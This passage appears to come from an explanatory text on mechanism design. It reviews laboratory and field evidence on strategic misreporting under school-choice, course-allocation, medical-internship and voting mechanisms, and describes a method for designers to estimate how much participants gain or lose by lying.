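In a laboratory, researchers know each participant's true ranking because they set how much that participant is paid for each object. *An experimental study on the incentives of the probabilistic serial mechanism* (Hugh-Jones, Kurino and Vanberg, 2014) tested people in simple PS situations, only some of which rewarded lying. Participants seldom lied where lying was a Nash equilibrium, meaning a best response to what everyone else did, but a significant share lied where they had nothing to gain. The survey *Experiments on Matching Markets* (Hakimov and Kübler,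 2019) adds that some participants also lied under RSD. PS was significantly more efficient than RSD in some of the situations tested and no different in others.

Incentives predict behaviour better for the Boston mechanism. In a 2006 experiment by Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez, 432 students played in markets where 36 people competed for 36 seats at seven schools. Each played once and knew only their own payoffs, their district school and the number of seats. Under deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof for students, 55% to 72% ranked the schools honestly, depending on how the researchers set their preferences. Significantly fewer did so under Boston, and Hakimov and Kübler report that every later study replicated this gap. Participants had priority at their district school, so under Boston they could easily see that listing it first guaranteed them a seat there.

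### How much efficiency survives lying

In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) tested two manipulable mechanisms in which it is harder for participants to find a lie that helps them. These were the rank-minimizing mechanism and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA), which removes some of the inefficiency of deferred acceptance by overriding priorities that don't help the students who hold them.

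In the experiment, 324 parents in Essex competed in groups of 18 for 18 seats at seven schools. A parent earned £55 for their first choice, £40 for their second and so on down to £2 for their last. They could see how many people had priority over them at each school and how many others liked it best. The table shows the share of parents who ranked the schools honestly and the average rank of the schools parents got, where 1 is a first choice.

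| Mechanism | Parents who reported honestly | Average rank if everyone is honest | Average rank in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 26% | 2.72 | 2.84 |
| EADA | 29% | 2.44 | 2.74 |
| Rank-minimizing | 23% | 1.66 | 2.35 |

The differences in honesty are not statistically significant. But lying did much more damage under the rank-minimizing mechanism, reducing its advantage over deferred acceptance from 1.06 ranks with honest rankings to 0.49. A designer who calculated the deficit from honest rankings would have expected more than twice the improvement that parents got. Lying helped parents only under the rank-minimizing mechanism, and only 6% of the lies there did so.

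Of the measures described earlier, obvious manipulability fits these experiments best. The Boston mechanism is obviously manipulable when students have fixed priorities, and people lie more under it than under deferred acceptance. The rank-minimizing mechanism has a degree of strategyproofness of 0, but its manipulations aren't obvious, and parents lied about as often under it as under deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof. This evidence is limited, because so few parents were honest under deferred acceptance that the rank-minimizing mechanism had little room to do worse. Honesty under deferred acceptance has ranged from 16% to over 90% across experiments, so a rate from one laboratory is a poor guide to the rate in another setting.

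### Harvard's course draft

Budish and Cantillon (2012), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, studied the manipulable draft that Harvard Business School used to assign courses, with data on both the rankings students submitted and their true preferences. Students submitted a ranking of courses, and a computer put the students in random order and gave each one course per round, reversing the order after every round.

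A small example shows how lying helps. Two students each need two courses out of a, b, c and d, which have one seat each. Student 1 ranks them a, b, c, d, and student 2 ranks them b, c, d, a. If student 1 goes first and is honest, they get a, student 2 gets b and c, and student 1 is left with d. If student 1 instead lists b first, they get b, student 2 gets c and d, and student 1 still gets a in the last turn. If student 2 goes first, the lie changes nothing. Student 1 should therefore ask first for the popular course and leave the one nobody else wants until later.

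*Strategic Behavior in Multi-unit Assignment Problems*, an earlier paper on the same data, confirms that Harvard's students did this, ranking popular courses too high and making them even more crowded. The incentive doesn't shrink in a large market because, as under the Boston mechanism, a student gains by knowing which courses fill up early, not by influencing when they do.

Budish and Cantillon found that this behaviour caused significant welfare losses, but that students were still better off than they would have been under RSD. This is because the first student under RSD takes a whole schedule at once, including courses that they barely want and others want badly, which Budish and Cantillon call callousness. Suppose student 2 ranks b, a, c, d instead. Under RSD, whoever goes first takes a and b and the other gets c and d, whereas the draft always gives both students their favourite. The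 Harvard result is therefore strong evidence that a manipulable mechanism can beat a strategyproof one even after people lie, but it doesn't carry over to problems where each person gets a single object, since RSD isn't callous there.

### The Israeli internship lottery

Medical graduates in Israel spend a year as interns at one of about 25 hospitals. RSD assigned them until 2014, when a more efficient mechanism replaced it. Its designers, Bronfman, Alon and colleagues (2015), in *Redesigning the Israeli Medical Internship Match*, followed a "Do No Harm" principle, under which almost all participants should prefer the new mechanism to the old one. It works as follows:

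1. A computer simulates RSD many times on the submitted rankings to estimate each intern's chances at each hospital.
2. It values a hospital at (25 − rank)², so a first choice is worth 576 points, a second choice 529 and a last choice 0.
3. A linear program trades chances between interns to maximise the total points, without leaving any intern with fewer expected points than under RSD.
4. A final lottery assigns the interns with the new chances.

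The protection in step 3 applies to the submitted ranking, so an intern who lies gives it up. Lying can still benefit the intern, because chances at popular hospitals obtained in step 1 may be traded for something better in step 3.

Rosenfeld and Hassidim (2020), in *Too smart for their own good*, surveyed two classes of interns after their assignments were final. They asked the interns to rank the hospitals as if they could choose freely, and to paste in the ranking they had submitted. The researchers then reran the government's code, replacing one intern's submitted ranking at a time with the true one.

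| | Class of 2018 | Class of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Interns who answered | 239 of 640 | 116 of 692 |
| Interns who had submitted their true ranking | 0 | 4 |
| Would have done better by being honest, with other lists unchanged | 61.7% | 67.4% |
| Average rise in expected utility from being honest | 7% | 16% |
| Average change in expected utility compared with honest RSD | Less than +1% | −1% |

The difference in the last row is not statistically significant in either year, so lying eliminated the gain from the new mechanism. In the 2018 class, 71% had used past statistics to predict what others would want. 10% said they had replaced their first choice with a more achievable hospital, and 47% said they had done so with their second or third choice.

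Between the two surveys, Hassidim presented the 2018 results at the interns' annual conference, which 80% to 90% of them attend, and told them most would do better by being honest. The 2019 class still lied almost as much as the 2018 class.

The survey probably exaggerates how much interns lied. The average correlation between true and submitted rankings in 2018 was only 0.11, which is hard to reconcile with 90% saying they had kept their first choice. Few people can carefully rank 25 hospitals, especially the ones in the middle, and the questionnaire listed them in random order. Some of the difference between the two rankings is therefore probably noise. Official data provide firmer evidence of misreporting. From 2013 to 2018, the average rank of Ichilov, a highly desired hospital, worsened from 3.5 to 5.1, while that of HaCarmel, a mid-ranked one, improved from 11.2 to 8.4. This is what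 we would expect if interns were giving up on popular hospitals.

The comparison with RSD also favours RSD by assuming that everyone would report honestly under RSD. In a 2002 laboratory experiment on housing by Chen and Sönmez, only about 74% of participants did.

### Lying when it can't help

Misreporting is also common in real markets with strategyproof mechanisms. The clearest case is admission to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology, which use deferred acceptance. Some programmes let applicants rank the same place separately with and without funding. In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found that a large fraction ranked an unfunded place above a funded one in the same programme. The funding carried no conditions, nobody would see the rankings, and the organisers had repeatedly told applicants that the mechanism was strategyproof.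 Rosenfeld and Hassidim put the rate of manipulation in this market at 20% or more.

Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, found that some American medical students applying for residencies tried in vain to manipulate the mechanism. Rosenfeld and Hassidim put the share at 17%.

Many of these lies don't harm the people who tell them. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, studied Australian college admissions and found that a non-negligible share of applicants submitted lists that could only hurt them, but that most of these mistakes didn't affect where they ended up. For example, an applicant with no chance of a funded place gets the same result even if they rank it too low.

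People also seem to make mistakes more often when the mistakes cost them less. After a reform in Hungary made funded university places much harder to get in some fields, Shorrer and Sóvágó found that obvious mistakes became more likely, especially among low-achieving applicants and those from well-off families. Mistakes still cost applicants an average of $114 to $365 in 2013.

Researchers disagree on who misreports. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017), which reviews evidence from several countries, links misreporting to lower cognitive ability and to expecting strong competition. Freer and colleagues, however, found that parents and students who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to be honest. Most of their participants (88%) passed a quiz on the rules, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason for misreporting in their study.

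Some people may also dislike being rejected by the option they listed first. They would then have a reason to list a realistic option first, even under RSD. The definition of strategyproofness doesn't cover such people, because it assumes people care only about what they get.

### What a zero or small ε is worth in practice

If a fifth of people misreport under a strategyproof mechanism, setting ε to 0 doesn't guarantee honest rankings. A designer who gives up exact strategyproofness may therefore lose less than the theory suggests, and the Harvard draft shows that the gain can outweigh the loss.

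A small ε doesn't guarantee honesty either. The argument that people ignore small gains assumes they know the gains are small. The Israeli interns had heard that few of them could gain by lying, and almost all lied anyway. This isn't a clean test of ε, because Rosenfeld and Hassidim call a mechanism "almost truthful" when few people can gain by lying, however much those few gain. But it suggests that a designer can't assume people will be honest because of a favourable calculation they haven't made themselves.

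Exact strategyproofness still has the advantage that honesty is the right advice for everyone. In the experiment with parents, most lies under deferred acceptance didn't change which school the liar got.

The Hungarian evidence suggests that designers should also look at how much people lose by lying, which ε doesn't measure. If honesty and lying lead to almost the same result, people have little reason to correct a mistaken strategy. Basteck, Klaus and Kübler (2018) studied school admissions in which some seats are assigned by grades and the rest by lottery. Under deferred acceptance, the lottery seats made students more truthful, both in theory and in an experiment. A student with poor grades loses nothing by leaving out a top school that admits only on grades, but gives up a chance of admission if the school fills some seats by lottery.

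### Neural networks that learn to lie

Laboratory participants may miss lies that better-prepared voters would find. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) looked for such lies by training over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to vote strategically under eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates.

Each network received one voter's utilities and one of six kinds of information about the election, such as the number of first places for each candidate, the winner if everyone voted honestly, or the majority matrix, which lists who beats whom in pairwise comparisons. It then chose a ranking to submit. The researchers measured the change in the voter's expected utility compared with an honest vote, divided by the gap in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates. The result is on the same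 scale as ε, but it is an average over random elections rather than the value in the worst one. The researchers also calculated the average gain of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot.

Their results differ from the worst-case comparisons:

- **Borda** was highly manipulable, and small networks were enough to learn how. Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, had the same weakness.
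- **Instant runoff** was quite resistant when networks had limited information, although the ideal manipulator did well against it. By contrast, when Berker and colleagues count how many honest votes a lie can be worth, instant runoff does much worse than Borda.
- **Minimax and Split Cycle** were the least manipulable overall. Both always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Minimax otherwise elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is narrowest, and Split Cycle ignores the narrowest defeat in each majority cycle.

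The type of information mattered too. In two of the three models used to generate elections, large enough networks could profitably manipulate all eight rules knowing only the majority matrix. In the third, which places voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks failed against Minimax, Split Cycle and Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores. With six candidates, knowing only how many first-place votes each candidate had helped little except under plurality.

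Manipulability can also depend on whether the number of voters is odd or even. Stable Voting, a refinement of Split Cycle, was barely manipulable with 11 voters but clearly more so with 10, because an even number allows exact pairwise ties.

A network's failure to learn a profitable lie doesn't prove that none exists, since a different network design might find one. The networks also faced honest opponents, and the researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of elections. The results are most useful for small committees that publish little about their members' preferences. If members learn the majority matrix from a straw poll, for example, Borda is a poor choice.

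### Estimating the gains people actually get

A designer can adapt the method from the Israeli study to test a mechanism in a pilot or after its first year:

1. **Keep every submitted ranking**, along with the lottery numbers and the code that produced the result.
2. **Ask for true rankings after the assignment is final**, when people have no reason to lie. Take the submitted rankings from the official records, since people may misremember them. Ask how much they prefer each option to the next, at least for their top few.
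3. **Check that respondents are typical** by comparing their submitted rankings with everyone else's.
4. **Look for lies that need no survey**, such as ranking an unfunded place above the same place with funding, or a sudden drop in the popularity of the most competitive options after a change of mechanism.
5. **Run the mechanism again for each respondent**, once with the submitted list, once with the true list, and once with the best list a search can find. Leave everyone else's list unchanged and use the same random draws each time.

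With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, two differences in expected utility then matter:

realised gain = (utility from the submitted list) − (utility from the true list)

available gain = (utility from the best list) − (utility from the true list)

In the three-agent PS example, agent 1's realised gain from falsely listing b first is 0.05 if b is worth 0.9 to the agent and −0.05 if b is worth 0.6. If the average realised gain is negative, as in Israel, people who lie are hurting themselves on average, and better advice could help. If it is positive, lying benefits them, and more people will probably learn to do it. A large available gain is a warning even if nobody has found the lie that achieves it.

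The designer should repeat the calculation with several plausible utility functions. Rosenfeld and Hassidim did this with three, and found that honesty would have helped between 59% and 77% of the 2018 class, depending on which functions the interns and the mechanism used.

The last step is to calculate the deficit using true rankings and the lists people submitted. The designer should compare this with RSD, assuming a realistic rate of misreporting there too. Submitted rankings can't stand in for true ones, even under a strategyproof mechanism. Artemov and colleagues show that strategic mistakes undermine preference estimates that assume everyone is honest. When colleges rank applicants strictly, it is safer to assume only that the outcome is stable, meaning that each applicant got their favourite among the colleges that would have admitted them.

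### Advice that is true

The advice a designer can truthfully give participants depends on the mechanism. Under RSD, it can be unconditional: "No other list can give you a better chance of what you want, and listing a popular option first doesn't hurt your chances of the others." If people can choose in turn, the designer can let them do so instead of asking for a list. *Strategy-proofness of stochastic assignment mechanisms* (Schmelzer, 2017) reports earlier evidence that people play their best strategy more often when they choose in turn.

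Under a partially strategyproof mechanism, the advice to rank honestly needs a condition. For the hybrid with 40% PS, three agents and three objects, the advice could be: "An honest ranking is best for you if your second choice is worth at most 90% as much to you as your first, counting your last choice as zero. Otherwise, you could gain at most about 3% of the difference in value between your first and last choices by changing your ranking." People with two nearly equal favourites can then see that they have little to gain by ranking dishonestly.

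Under the naive Boston mechanism, no such advice is possible, because honesty can cost a family its guaranteed seat.

Advice based on averages is also risky. Most Israeli interns would have done better by being honest, but about 38% of the 2018 respondents would not have, given what others submitted. If everyone else had been honest, honesty would have been better for 90%, so the advice becomes more accurate as more people follow it. A simulator that let participants test their own lists might convince those who gain from honesty, but it would also show the rest how to gain by lying.
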